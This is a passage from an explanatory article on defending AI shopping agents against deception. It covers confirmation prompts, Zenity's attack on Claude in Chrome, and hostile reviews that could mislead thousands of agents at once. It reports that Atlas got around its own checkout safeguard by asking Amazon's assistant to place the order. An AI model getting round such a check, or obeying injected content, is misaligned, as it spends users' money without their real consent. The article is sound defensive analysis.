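Even a user who reads a warning carefully may lack the information to decide. SOPGuard's warning names the two sites involved but, as the researchers describe it, doesn't show the text that would move between them. A user who had asked for a message about the kettle might expect a warning about the shop and the mail provider, and approve a message that also contained card details. OpenAI's approach is better here because it can show the information that would be sent. But this helps only if the user can recognise that information, and it wouldn't expose harmful code behind a harmless-looking step, as in Zenity's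 attack on Claude in Chrome.

A useful confirmation prompt for buying a kettle would show the model, price, seller and delivery address. It should appear somewhere the agent can't click, so that a deceived agent can't approve its own request. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend reserving certain sensitive actions for real users in this way. But the prompt has to cover the purchase itself, because Atlas bypassed its own checkout safeguard by asking Amazon's assistant to place the order. And a shopper who trusts the agent's biased comparison will still approve kettle B.

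Software could ask users for permission less often by predicting their answers. The UW Security and Privacy Research Lab lists a May 2026 study that built such a model from people's permission decisions. Its rationale is that conventional permission systems don't suit agents. Prediction should reduce fatigue from repeated requests, but a predicted approval isn't evidence that the user agreed to the action.

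### One deceived worker or thousands of agents

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker, who isn't expected to detect every lie. The employer's other systems cap refunds and flag suspicious emails, which limits how much one successful lie can cost the company. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human in the agent's position should have, and then build them.

The comparison supports the case for limits, but deceiving many agents is usually easier than deceiving many people. A con artist generally has to deceive workers one at a time, and they may respond differently or warn one another. A single hostile review can reach thousands of agents running on the same model, and wording that fools one may fool most of them. The attacker can also practise on a private copy of an agent without alerting anyone.

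A spending limit that is adequate for one worker can be inadequate for many agents. If each agent can spend $50 without approval, one deceived agent can lose at most $50 in a single purchase, but a review that deceives 10,000 agents can cause losses of up to $500,000. A developer would also need limits across accounts, such as a pause when many agents suddenly send money to the same new seller, because each purchase might look ordinary on its own.

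Scale also helps defenders, because a company that notices the pattern can protect every user at once. Parker points to Chrome's automatic updates as a way to distribute fixes quickly. Such fixes help most when losses are reversible, since a fix can prevent the next 10,000 purchases but can't retrieve a login code that an attacker has already used.
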